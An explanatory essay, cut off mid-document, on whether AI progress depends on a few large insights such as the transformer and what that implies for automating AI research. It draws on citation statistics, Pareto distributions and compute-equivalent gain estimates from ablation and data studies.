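# Do a few big insights drive AI progress, and can AI produce them?

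## What does the argument claim?

AI research is the work of making AI systems more capable, cheaper to run or easier to control. Until recently, people did nearly all of it. AI systems now do a growing share, mostly programming and running experiments, and several companies say they aim to hand over the rest. If they managed this soon, it would matter a great deal, because a system that can do AI research can help build its own successor.

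Some people think that progress in AI depends on a few very valuable ideas, such as the transformer, scaling laws and learning from human feedback. AI systems have become good at small research tasks with a clear goal, but coming up with ideas that valuable may require a different ability. If so, skill at small tasks, which is the usual evidence, is a poor guide to when AI could take over AI research.

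### Language models and research agents

A language model is a program that predicts text. It is built around a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, and training adjusts those values to improve its predictions. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which may be a word or a piece of one. The training procedure then adjusts the values to make the token that actually came next more likely. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and later of Safe Superintelligence, explained the appeal of pretraining in an interview that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2025 as *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said that nobody has to choose the data, because pretraining uses all of it, and that a company that adds data and computation can be fairly sure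 of getting a better model.

A model fresh from pretraining continues text, which often doesn't answer a question well. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fixes much of this problem. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

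Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces human preference with an automatic check. The language model gets a problem in mathematics or programming, works through perhaps thousands of steps and submits a solution. A checker grades the solution, and the grade becomes the training signal for every step that led to it. Sutskever told Patel that in the simplest form of the method, the model learns nothing until it has a solution to submit. The method suits problems, such as sudoku, whose answers are easier to check than to find. Jason Wei calls this property asymmetry of verification in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*. Choosing a research direction mostly lacks it, because the choice can take years to evaluate.

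An AI research agent is a language model connected to software that lets it repeatedly write files, run programs and read the output. In AI research, the agent typically proposes a change to a method, writes the code, runs the experiment, reads the results and decides what to try next. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) divided the stages of a scientific project among six agents and tried four times to have them produce a machine learning paper with no human help along the way. Three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth produced a paper that was accepted by Agents4Science 2025, an experimental venue that required an AI system as first author.

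Often a person supplies the direction and the agents carry out the work. Jack Clark's May 2026 essay *Automating AI Research* describes an experiment at Anthropic, the AI company he co-founded. A researcher gave a team of agents an approach to a safety problem, and the agents then worked on their own and beat a baseline designed by people. However, the test was small in scale, and the agents' techniques did not carry over to a production model.

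### Insights and incremental work

The argument depends on a distinction between two sorts of research. An insight is a new idea or direction that changes what a field works on or how. The standard example is the transformer, a neural network design published in 2017. It lets each word in a passage draw directly on the other words, so the network doesn't have to work through the passage in order. That made it practical to train on far more text, and most large language models since then have used some version of it. Clark counts it among the field's rare paradigm-shifting ideas, along with the mixture-of-experts model, a network with many parts that uses only a few of them for any given input.

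Incremental work improves a known method toward a known goal. One example is speeding up a kernel, a piece of code that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a particular kind of chip. A faster kernel lowers the cost of every training run that uses it, but it doesn't change anyone's understanding of how AI works.

Kernel work is also well specified, because the goal and the measure of success are set in advance. The same is true of a test in which Anthropic asks its own models to speed up code that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor as much as possible. By Clark's account, the average speedup rose from 2.9 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to 52 times with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A human researcher is expected to need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of four times. These figures come from Anthropic itself, and they are typical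 of the successes whose meaning is disputed.

### The four steps

Set out in order, the argument runs:

1. Most of the value of AI research lies in a few insights.
2. Producing insights takes an ability different from the one that incremental work takes.
3. Current AI models have shown the ability to do incremental work and have not shown the ability to produce insights.
4. So their success at well-specified tasks is weak evidence that AI will soon take over AI research.

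People rarely state the whole argument. They assert parts of it, often while discussing another topic, such as careers or company strategy. Some accept the first three steps but not the fourth.

The claim that a few insights hold much of the value is probably the most popular part of the argument. In *leogao's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, the AI researcher Leo Gao writes that "research impact is super super long tailed", and thinks research is hardly worth doing for anyone who isn't aiming at the tail. (A long or heavy tail means that a few items hold a large share of the total, so the average is a poor guide to the largest.) Wei, in *AI research is a max-performance domain*, similarly argues that one seminal contribution, such as starting a new paradigm, outweighs a researcher's incompetence at nearly everything else in the job. He claims to know a top AI researcher who would probably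 fail a basic coding interview. Both are advising human researchers from experience and give no figures. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* comes closer to a historical claim. It lists four breakthroughs behind today's language models and remarks that such shifts seem to arrive at a different rate from the steady small gains.

Sutskever made the best-known recent version of the claim. He told Patel that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years, in which companies applied more and more data and computation to one recipe. He thought another hundredfold increase would make a difference but not transform everything, so the field was "back to the age of research again, just with big computers", and with "more companies than ideas by quite a bit". He pointed out that the early demonstrations took little computation. AlexNet, the image-recognition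 network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, needed two graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of AI's computation), and no single experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64.

The Decoder (2025) reported his clarification that current methods would keep delivering improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing. Headlines had made his view sound like an announcement that scaling was over. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, takes a similar line in an interview with CMSWire. He says that "one or two more big breakthroughs" may be necessary before artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across the full range of mental work, but that existing techniques still have plenty of room for improvement.

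Sutskever's history can also support the other side. By his account, "scaling" was one insight followed by about five years of execution, and it isn't obvious how to divide the credit for those years. Patel raised a similar point with him, saying that the transformer did not become famous at once and that people built on it as it kept working with more and more computation. Sutskever agreed. If an idea gets much of its value from the work that comes after it, then whether "most of the value lies in a few insights" is partly a choice about how to assign credit. The first step of the argument therefore depends on how unequal the value of research ideas is, and on whether AI's progress in particular has come from a few large ones.

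This supposedly separate ability is usually called research taste, the capacity to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before the results are in. According to leogao, the choice of direction matters more than anything else, and "most well executed research is still useless because it was the wrong direction". When Patel asked Sutskever to describe his own taste, he spoke of beauty, simplicity and a correct understanding of how the brain works. Together these form a belief that keeps a researcher going when experiments come out wrong. A failed experiment may mean a bad idea or a bug in the code, and the data alone won't always show which. An agent that simply follows its score would drop the idea in both cases.

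But in the same interview, Sutskever said that in the earlier age of research, people tried one thing after another until something interesting happened. This is a much humbler picture of discovery, and it sounds like incremental work by people alert to interesting results. If the large ideas came about this way, the second step is weaker, because a system that can run a great many decent experiments might find insights without any special talent for them. Finding out requires examining how people actually found the transformer, scaling laws and learning from feedback, whether the most valuable ideas were also the hardest to think of, and whether many low-effort attempts can replace good judgement.

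Thomas Wolf, who co-founded the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, writes that the field is building "very obedient students, not revolutionaries". He would rather test whether a model can challenge its own training data or ask a non-obvious question that opens a new line of research. In 2026 the team at AI as Normal Technology, a publication known for its stance in the debate over self-improving AI, reported from its own tests that open-ended research "remains challenging for frontier AI agents". The team called the findings tentative and included a section on its own possible biases.

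Sutskever suggested why a model could score so well and still fall short. He asked Patel to imagine two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and he said today's models are like the first student, but even more extreme. Companies choose the tasks for reinforcement learning, and he suspects they base them partly on the tests they want a new model to do well on. In his view, models also "generalize dramatically worse than people", so their skill doesn't extend far beyond the tasks they trained on. He offered this as a possible explanation, without measurements to support it.

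The third step is the most likely to be out of date, because Sutskever was speaking in November 2025 and the models have changed several times since. It is also less clear-cut than it looks, because some of the recorded failures have more to do with execution than insight. Trehan and Chopra's agents drifted from the plan while carrying it out, lost track of earlier context and fell back on defaults from their training data. Checking this step means asking separately whether AI can find new problems as well as solve given ones, whether it can combine known ideas in unusual ways, whether training pushes it toward conventional answers, whether it can tell which ideas are worth pursuing, and what it has discovered so far.

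The conclusion is that success at well-specified tasks gives little reason to expect AI to take over AI research next year, though it could still happen. How much a result should shift a person's belief depends on a ratio: how likely the result was if the takeover is near, divided by how likely it was if the takeover is not near. In an example with invented numbers, someone gives a 20% chance that the takeover is near, and high scores were certain to appear in that case. If the scores were 80% likely to appear anyway, the ratio is 1.25, and the 20% should rise to about 24%. If they were only 20% likely otherwise, the ratio is 5, and the 20% should rise to about 56%. Someone who accepts the argument's first three steps believes the likelihood was something like 80%, since models without any gift for insight would do well on such tests too. The scores still count for a little, because a system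 that couldn't program or run an experiment could hardly take over the field.

If a few insights hold most of the value in AI research, AI systems could take over half of researchers' working hours and provide only a small part of that value. Many researchers have reasoned the other way. In Epoch AI's 2024 *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, six participants predicted that systems able to pass tests of implementing and debugging experiments would significantly automate the field's work. Some described their jobs in a way that suggested such systems might cover half their working hours. One participant warned that the overall effect might be much larger or much smaller than such an estimate implies.

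Clark asks in his essay whether AI research is more like discovering general relativity, a radical new idea that remade its subject, or more like building with Lego, brick by brick. He thinks most of AI's progress has come from brick-by-brick work. People take a system that works, make some part of it larger, see what breaks, find the engineering fix and enlarge it again. Much of the rest is running known experiments with different settings.

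Clark's view does not fit neatly into either camp. He grants most of the third step, since he thinks AI cannot yet invent radical new ideas. But he still puts the chance that AI could build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, because he suspects that incremental work may be enough. This leaves a gap between the third and fourth steps that an account of genius cannot close. Whether the fourth step follows depends on what AI's skill at incremental work leads to, and in particular on how far a field can advance through such work alone.

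## How unequal is the value of research ideas?

Leo Gao's claim about the long tail of research impact is hard to check without a number, such as the share of total value that comes from the best 1% of ideas. If every idea were worth the same, that share would be 1%. For a few insights to account for most of the value, it would have to exceed 50%. Even that may be too weak a test, since 1% of a large literature is still thousands of papers.

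### Two kinds of heavy tail

The economist Vilfredo Pareto studied wealth by plotting the fraction of people who owned more than a given amount, as *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) recounts. In the distribution that bears his name, this fraction falls as a fixed power of the amount. If the least valuable idea is worth m, the fraction of ideas worth more than x is

(m / x)^α

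With α = 2, one idea in 100 is worth more than ten times the minimum, and one in 10,000 is worth more than a hundred times the minimum. A smaller α means a heavier tail.

The share of the top fraction p follows from this. An idea belongs to the top fraction if it is worth more than m × p^(−1/α). In a Pareto distribution, the ideas above any cut-off are worth, on average, α/(α − 1) times the cut-off, just as all the ideas together are worth, on average, α/(α − 1) times m. So an idea in the top group is worth p^(−1/α) times the overall average. Multiplying by the size of the group, p, gives its share of the total:

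share = p^(1 − 1/α)

| α | Top 0.1% hold | Top 1% hold | Top 20% hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 5% | 34% |
| 2 | 3% | 10% | 45% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 22% | 58% |
| 1.16 | 39% | 53% | 80% |

The last row is the 80/20 rule. The formula works only when α is above 1. Below that, the average is infinite and essentially all of the total lies in the tail, as *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* explains. Many papers quote an exponent that is larger by one, because they describe how many items have a value near x rather than how many exceed x. For example, *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) gives 2.16 for the 80/20 rule.

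The main alternative is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. It tends to appear when many independent factors multiply. A paper's impact might be the product of factors such as the importance of the question, the quality of the work and the timing, so that a low score on any of them shrinks the whole product. Like a Pareto distribution, a log-normal one has many small values and a few huge ones, but its tail eventually thins out faster. On a plot with two logarithmic axes, a Pareto tail is a straight line, while a log-normal tail bends downward.

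In practice the bend can be very hard to see. The top 1% hold 22% of the total under both a log-normal distribution whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 1.54 and a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5. The two separate only much further out. The top 0.01%, which is a single paper in a sample of 10,000, holds about 1.5% of the total under the log-normal and 4.6% under the Pareto.

### What citation counts show

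Citations are the usual measure of a paper's influence. In 1965 Derek de Solla Price argued that they follow a power law, which is Pareto's pattern. *How Popular is Your Paper?*, by the physicist S. Redner, later counted the citations that 783,339 papers from 1981 had received by June 1997. About 47% had none, and only 64 had more than 1,000. The tail of the distribution appeared to follow Pareto's pattern, with α of about 2.

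By the formula, the top 1% of papers should hold about 10% of the citations, but Redner's curve for the most cited papers puts their share at about 23%. The formula assumes that every item follows the Pareto pattern. In these data only the most cited papers do, and the many papers with few or no citations lower the average. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) warns that a share calculated from an assumed law can fit the data worse than the law itself seemed to.

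The second study, *Citation Statistics From 110 Years of Physical Review* (Redner, 2005), used 353,268 physics papers and found that a different curve, the log-normal distribution, fitted better over much of the range. It counted only citations within the *Physical Review* journals, and for highly cited papers the true totals are typically three to five times larger. *Citation Networks in High Energy Physics* found another good fit, two power laws joined together. Nobody has settled which curve is right, but it may not matter much for the top 1%, whose share of citations can be calculated directly from the counts.

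Citations to machine learning papers are also very unequal. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2025) covers 60,406 papers from seven leading AI and language-processing conferences between 2014 and 2024. It measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every paper has the same number of citations and approaches 1 if one paper has them all. The coefficient was between 0.6 and 0.8 at every conference, and NeurIPS, one of the largest, was often among the most unequal.

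However, a Gini coefficient does not determine what share of citations the top papers hold. With a coefficient of 0.7, the top 1% would hold about 19% of citations if the distribution were log-normal and about 44% if it were Pareto throughout. Ma and colleagues found that 283 NeurIPS papers, or 1.5% of the conference's papers, have at least 1,000 citations each, so together they hold at least 12% of its 2.4 million citations. The true share is higher because some of these papers have many times that number.

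At the Brazilian Conference on Intelligent Systems, a much smaller venue, the top 1% of 1,046 papers received 27% of the citations, and half the papers have two or fewer, according to *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026). The 27% share is close to the figure from Redner's 1981 papers, which came from all the sciences.

The top 1% of papers seem to hold roughly a quarter of the citations, which is very unequal but well short of a majority. In Redner's first sample, the top 1% is nearly 8,000 papers, and the most cited paper received 8,907 of the 6.7 million citations, or about 0.13%.

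### Hanson's case against lumpiness

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has used evidence of this kind to argue that AI does not depend on a few big ideas. He calls progress "lumpy" when it comes from a few big advances rather than many small ones. His usual opponent, Eliezer Yudkowsky, thought a few key insights might put one team's AI far ahead of everyone else's.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, Hanson said that the lumpiness of citations seems to be the same in every field and at every time, and that the most cited papers receive a relatively small fraction of all citations. He thought studies of innovation also suggest that "most innovation is lots of little things", with a few bigger things once in a while. For example, he said the speed and efficiency of the best available locomotive had risen fairly smoothly since about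 1800. He thought AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, looked like a lump, but no bigger than others in the previous 70 years of computing.

The claim about citations holds up fairly well. *Universality of citation distributions for academic institutions and journals* (2014) found averages of 0.67 within institutions, which is inside the 0.6 to 0.8 range for AI conferences, and 0.58 within journals, which is just below it. Citations in computer science were already at least as unequal before the deep learning boom, when *The skewness of computer science* (2009) reported 0.73 for journal papers and 0.88 for conference papers. At ICLR, the machine learning conference with the highest citation counts in Ma and colleagues' data, the mean number of citations per paper is 6.6 times the median, compared with 6.3 times in high-energy physics. These comparisons are rough because the studies cover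 different periods and count citations over different lengths of time.

There is less support for the claim that lumpiness is constant over time. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, analysed 7.2 million computer science papers. The yearly Gini coefficient of citations rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 after 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, then fell slightly. They excluded papers with no citations in a given year, so the levels can't be compared with the earlier ones, but the rise can. If citations were log-normally distributed, this rise would increase the top 1% of papers' share of citations from about 13% to about 19%. Ma and colleagues found no steady increase in inequality at individual conferences. At most of them, inequality was lowest around 2019 to 2021 and then rose again.

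But similar citation curves may not mean similar progress. Citations are about as concentrated at the Brazilian conference as in world science, yet a paper at its 99th percentile has only 47 citations, while the median ICLR paper has 35. Concentration measures how far the best papers stand above the rest of their group, so it can be high even in a group where no paper changed the field. Researchers may also cite the best available paper on a topic, however large or small an advance it was. Citations would then depend on how an idea ranks against others in its field rather than on the size of the advance, and every field would have a similar curve even if some had progressed much more than others. It would be a little surprising if this happened in every field, though academics do have similar citing habits across fields.

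Hanson makes another argument, which doesn't rely on citations, in a 2022 blog post, *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* He grants that change is often lumpy in a narrow technology but says the lumps average out over a wider one. "Mental tasks" are a very wide category, so a single insight that improved all of them at once would have to be far larger than a breakthrough in energy or transport. He also told AI Impacts that big insights usually need many small matching ones before they work, which spreads out their effect.

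How well large advances average out into a smooth trend depends on how heavy the tail of the distribution is. If the values of 1,000 advances follow a Pareto distribution with α = 3, the largest contributes about 1% of the total, too little to notice in the overall trend. At α = 1.16, it contributes about 39%. Small steps can also add up to a sudden result. The work that led to the first nuclear bomb included many improvements that produced no explosion on their own, and the first working device then took the yield from nothing to about 22 kilotons. Progress would have looked like a single jump to someone measuring only the yield, but steady to someone counting technical advances.

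### From citations to value

Citation counts partly measure fame. Price observed that papers with many citations go on to gain more, which he called cumulative advantage. Redner tested this by grouping physics papers by their existing citations and counting the new citations each group received in 2000. The rate of new citations rose almost in proportion to existing ones, so a paper with 100 citations was about ten times as likely to gain another as a paper with ten.

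Well-known papers might keep gaining citations because they stay useful, but Redner described a simpler process that gives the same result. An author picks a paper at random and cites either that paper or one from its reference list. Well-known papers appear in more reference lists, so they gain citations faster, even though nobody has judged their quality. Two equally good papers could end up with very different citation counts because one had an early lead. To that extent, citations exaggerate how unequal ideas are, though how much of a paper's success is luck is a separate question. Incentives probably make the exaggeration worse. Bhattacharya and Packalen (2020), in *Stagnation and Scientific Incentives*, observe that citations have become the dominant way to evaluate scientists, which gives researchers a reason to work where citations are plentiful.

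Citations could just as easily understate the inequality. A paper with 10,000 citations has 100 times as many as a paper with 100, but it may have been worth 1,000 or 10,000 times as much to the field. If value grows with the square of citations, a Pareto exponent of 3 becomes 1.5, and the share of the top 1% rises from 5% to 22%. If value grows even faster, that share is higher still. Nobody has measured how citations convert into value, and this matters more to the argument than the choice between Pareto and log-normal curves. Someone who thinks value rises much faster than citations can accept all of Hanson's data and still believe that a handful of ideas drove most of AI's progress.

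Some important work also gets its citations late. A 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on the completeness of quantum mechanics received 36 citations from the *Physical Review* journals before 1980 and another 456 by June 2003, after physicists became interested in quantum information. Most of the machine learning papers in these studies are less than ten years old.

Patent prices put a monetary value on inventions. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Breakthroughs and the 'Long Tail' of Innovation* describes a similar pattern among inventions: almost all are useless, a few have moderate value and very few are breakthroughs. But the price of a patent reflects what its owner can earn from it, including by keeping competitors out, while much of the value of a basic idea goes to other people. Once the transformer paper was public, researchers everywhere could build on it, and most of what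 they gained never reached the company that produced the paper. Patent prices are a reasonable guide to the inequality of private returns, but they could badly misstate the value of the few ideas that matter most to the argument.

Citations and prices can also misassign credit. When researchers cite the transformer paper, they credit the original design, although the version in use may include years of other people's improvements. Citations can later give the original too little credit, because researchers may stop citing an idea once everyone relies on it. Lu and colleagues found that the transformer paper's share of citations peaked and then declined, as AlexNet's had, even though transformers are still widely used.

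Some of the difficulty would remain even with better counting. A modern language model needs both the transformer, or something that does the same job, and a very large amount of cheap computation. Removing either one would eliminate most of the progress. If each gets credit for everything that would be lost without it, each accounts for most of the value, and the two shares add up to nearly 200%.

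## Has AI progress come from a few large ideas?

Citations leave the value of AI's main ideas uncertain, but for language models, researchers can measure an idea's value more directly by how much computation it saves in training. They count computation in arithmetic steps called floating-point operations, or FLOP. The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which it cuts the computation needed to reach the same performance. If the old method needs 10^20 FLOP and the new one needs half that, the gain is 2. Performance usually means loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen before.

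In principle, gains multiply, so a method with a gain of 8 and another with a gain of 2 should together cut the computation by a factor of 16. Researchers therefore divide the credit by counting doublings, which is equivalent to taking logarithms. Eight is three doublings and two is one, so the first method gets 75% of the credit and the second gets 25%.

### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied this measure to test results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, the amount of text it trained on and its date, which stands in for everything researchers had learned by then. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Projected over 2014 to 2023,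 that rate would reduce the computation needed by a factor of about 22,000.

They then added a separate term for transformers and estimated that the design gave a 7.2-fold gain, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. Dividing the logarithm of 7.2 by the logarithm of 22,000 gives about 0.2, so the transformer would account for about a fifth of the progress, or almost two years at the usual pace. That is a large share for one paper, but most of the progress would still have come from other sources.

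The total is less certain than it looks. No comparison in the data shows a gain of even 10,000, and Ho and colleagues call their own projection naive. Their formula assumes that methods improve at a steady rate, and it can't separate better methods from better training text. Anson Ho, one of the two lead authors, later wrote for the research organisation Epoch AI that the formula also assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time, which he called "clearly false". He added that, on one critic's argument, the true rate might be up to nine times slower.

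After looking at a wider set of estimates and including the later stages of training, Ho guessed that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 10 each year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. At that rate, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. But both are transformers, and Ho doubted that the differences between their designs could explain such a large improvement.

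### Testing the improvements one by one

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the missing gains by experiment. They replaced one component of a small transformer, which had 3.6 million adjustable values, with an older version and measured how much more computation the network then needed to reach the same loss. Researchers call this test an ablation.

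The gains were small. A newer activation function, the simple operation a network applies to the signals passing through it, gave a gain of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding each token's position in the text gave a gain of 1.44. The largest gain, 1.87, came from moving the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network within a manageable range. Changing the schedule that sets the size of each training adjustment made a difference of less than 5%.

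Together, the improvements were worth even less than these figures imply. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer by reverting four components at once. If the separate gains had multiplied, the modern transformer would have been 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the separate gains gave an expected improvement of 21.7 times, but the measured improvement was 7.9 times.

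They attribute this to components being suited to the designs they were developed for. A Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping engines would exaggerate how much of the car's progress came from the engine. Multiplying the gains claimed in separate papers has the same problem. Those claims also tend to be too high. Gundlach and colleagues found that the paper proposing a method usually reports a larger gain than later tests do.

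They then included estimates from other studies for three things they hadn't tested: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. This brought the combined factor to about 76, which is still about 290 times smaller than 22,000.

### A gain that grows with scale

The ablations used very little computation, while the models in the history books used more every year. Gundlach and colleagues therefore trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes to see whether the gap between them changed. For each design, they measured how quickly the removable part of the loss fell as computation increased. (Some loss always remains, because no one can predict text perfectly.) If C is the amount of computation, the removable loss fell in proportion to

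C^(−0.067) for the LSTM

C^(−0.089) for the retro transformer

Although the exponents are close, the transformer's advantage roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in computation. Ten times as much computation cuts the transformer's removable loss by about 19%. The LSTM needs about 21 times as much (10^(0.089/0.067)) for the same improvement.

At about 10^15 FLOP, the retro transformer had a roughly sixfold advantage over the LSTM (the modern transformer's 7.9-fold advantage divided by 1.33). Gundlach and colleagues took 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP as the budget for 2023, based on the trend among notable models. Reaching that budget takes about seven tenfold increases in compute. If the advantage grew by a factor of 2.1 with each one, it would reach about 1,300-fold.

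They split this figure in two because developers did not get the full benefit straight away. A model's designers must divide their computing budget between a larger network and more training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published scaling laws and recommended putting most of any increase into the network. With ten times more computation, the network would grow 5.4 times and the text 1.9 times. In 2022, DeepMind researchers working on a model called Chinchilla showed that the text should grow at least as fast as the network. For the same increase in computation, the network would now grow 2.8 times and the text 3.5 times. Gundlach and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to calculate the gain from this correction, but did not train any models to test it.

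| Change | Gain | Doublings | Share of credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 8.5 | 72% |
| Kaplan's to Chinchilla's balance of size and text | 3.7 | 1.9 | 16% |
| All other improvements | 2.6 | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 11.7 | 100% |

The transformer's share is 72%, since the natural logarithm of 352 is 5.86 and that of the total, 3,360, is 8.12. Adding 1.31 for the Chinchilla correction brings the combined share to 88%. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000, but if other ideas accounted for the whole gap, the transformer's share would still be about 59%.

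A share of 59% or 72% is far above the 20% that Ho and colleagues found for the same idea. Their formula gives the transformer an almost constant gain, 6.6 at 10^22 FLOP and 7.2 at 10^25. If its real advantage grew with model size, the formula would have counted that growth as progress from new methods over time. A direct comparison by Hernandez and Brown in 2020 falls between the two estimates. They calculated that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less computation.

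The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives a simple example of the mistake in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Suppose the transformer is N times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025, and nobody has another idea in between. The standard method would record a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years, although the algorithms had not changed.

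The measured rate of progress depends just as much on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues compared a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers with two older designs. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs rose by 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stayed at twofold, which amounts to no progress. At a fixed 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have raised efficiency only about 20 times, less than the 32 times that Moore's law would give for hardware over the same period.

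### How far the result can be trusted

These figures seem to strongly support the argument's first step, that a few insights hold most of the value, but they come from very small experiments. The largest transformer had about 29 million parameters, compared with 1.5 billion in GPT-2. The final runs took three days on eight graphics processors. The LSTM experiments reached roughly 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curve by about five orders of magnitude.

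A small error in the slope becomes a large one over that distance. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction. Even when they fixed the curve to the loss measured at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they didn't, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction together accounted for most of the total in every case, so it is safer to say they contributed most of it than to give their share as 88%.

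The LSTMs had only one layer. A two-layer version did worse, but few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap with transformers. The networks read passages of 128 tokens, and longer passages would probably widen the gap, because transformers tend to do relatively better on them.

The remaining 12% may also be too low. In Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), Tillman cites two studies in which the gain from mixture-of-experts models grows with computation. One estimates a factor of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and the other a factor of 20 at 10^20, both well above the factor of 2 that Gundlach and colleagues assumed. But even if the 3,360 were multiplied by another 20, the transformer would still account for 53% of the progress. Its share would look ordinary only if there were several more gains of that size.

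### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same collection of web text and scored them by their loss on it, so their experiment could not detect progress in choosing the text. Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), thinks such progress made up most of the progress in about the preceding three years. Forecasters often estimate how much of AI's improvement came from extra computation and call the rest "algorithmic". Millidge argues that much of the rest came from better data.

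Millidge's main example is that Alibaba's Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2, even though the two have almost the same design and training method. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge amounts of artificially generated mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, similar to the material in tests. He also notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each had revenue of about $1 billion, most of it apparently from AI developers.

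Millidge admits that he offers no detailed evidence. The Qwen3 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better data, because Qwen3's training set was also larger, and training on a larger set takes more computation. But Millidge did propose a good test, which was to train old and new designs on both old and new data and see which change mattered more.

A year later, Patel and J. Han ran a version of it and published the results through the Dwarkesh Podcast as *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe, which includes the architecture and training settings, and one public collection of text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP. Losses on different collections aren't comparable, so they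 scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions.

Better data improved efficiency by a factor of 12.0 and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the total. However, the two gains overlap, so, as with the components of the transformer, the separate figures combine to more than the whole. Multiplying them gives 44, but Patel and Han report that changing both together improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years.

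The two studies mostly measure different things, so this result conflicts less than it seems to with the 72% for the transformer. Patel and Han start with GPT-2, which is already a transformer, so their comparison leaves out the largest idea in Gundlach and colleagues' account. They also searched for the best balance between network size and amount of text in every case, which removes the Chinchilla correction. Their 3.7 is therefore best compared with the 2.6 that Gundlach and colleagues found for everything else. Both results suggest that researchers made only modest gains by refining the transformer.

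Byrnes reached a similar view with a rougher method. Nanochat, a small public model, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for about 600 times less money. He guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, better data 8 and more efficient use of the hardware 2.5. He did not measure any of these factors separately, so they mainly show that these improvements could together explain the total. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to his post, lists many improvements since 2023. It attributes a gain of about 2 times to one of them, a training procedure called Muon, and reports a gain of more than 10 times on a single language test without any artificially generated data. Even that is much smaller than the 352-fold gain extrapolated for the transformer, if that extrapolation is roughly right.

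The data result has its own weaknesses. A small network has limited capacity, so removing junk from its training text helps it a lot. A large one may do better with all the text, junk included, and Patel and Han expect careful selection to matter less at the scale of commercial models. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study that compared datasets at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. The study's own new dataset gave a claimed tenfold gain, but most of the older ones were within a factor of 3 of one another. The choice of test also matters. The Pile, a collection that includes patents, computer code and scientific papers, did worse than the 2019 text, probably because the ten tests mainly reward knowledge of ordinary English prose.

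If data did contribute this much, the first step of the argument is weaker for the years since 2019. Better training text came from a long series of improvements in collecting web pages, extracting their text and filtering out the bad ones. One of the more sophisticated methods trains a small model to predict which pages will make a language model perform better. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out to Patel and Han that an automated researcher could test many such changes simply by trying them. This work is well specified, and it seems to have produced more of the measured gain in those years than changes to the model did. However, most of the collections in the experiment are selections from the same archive of web pages, and selection can improve a fixed stock of text only so much.

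### Reasoning training

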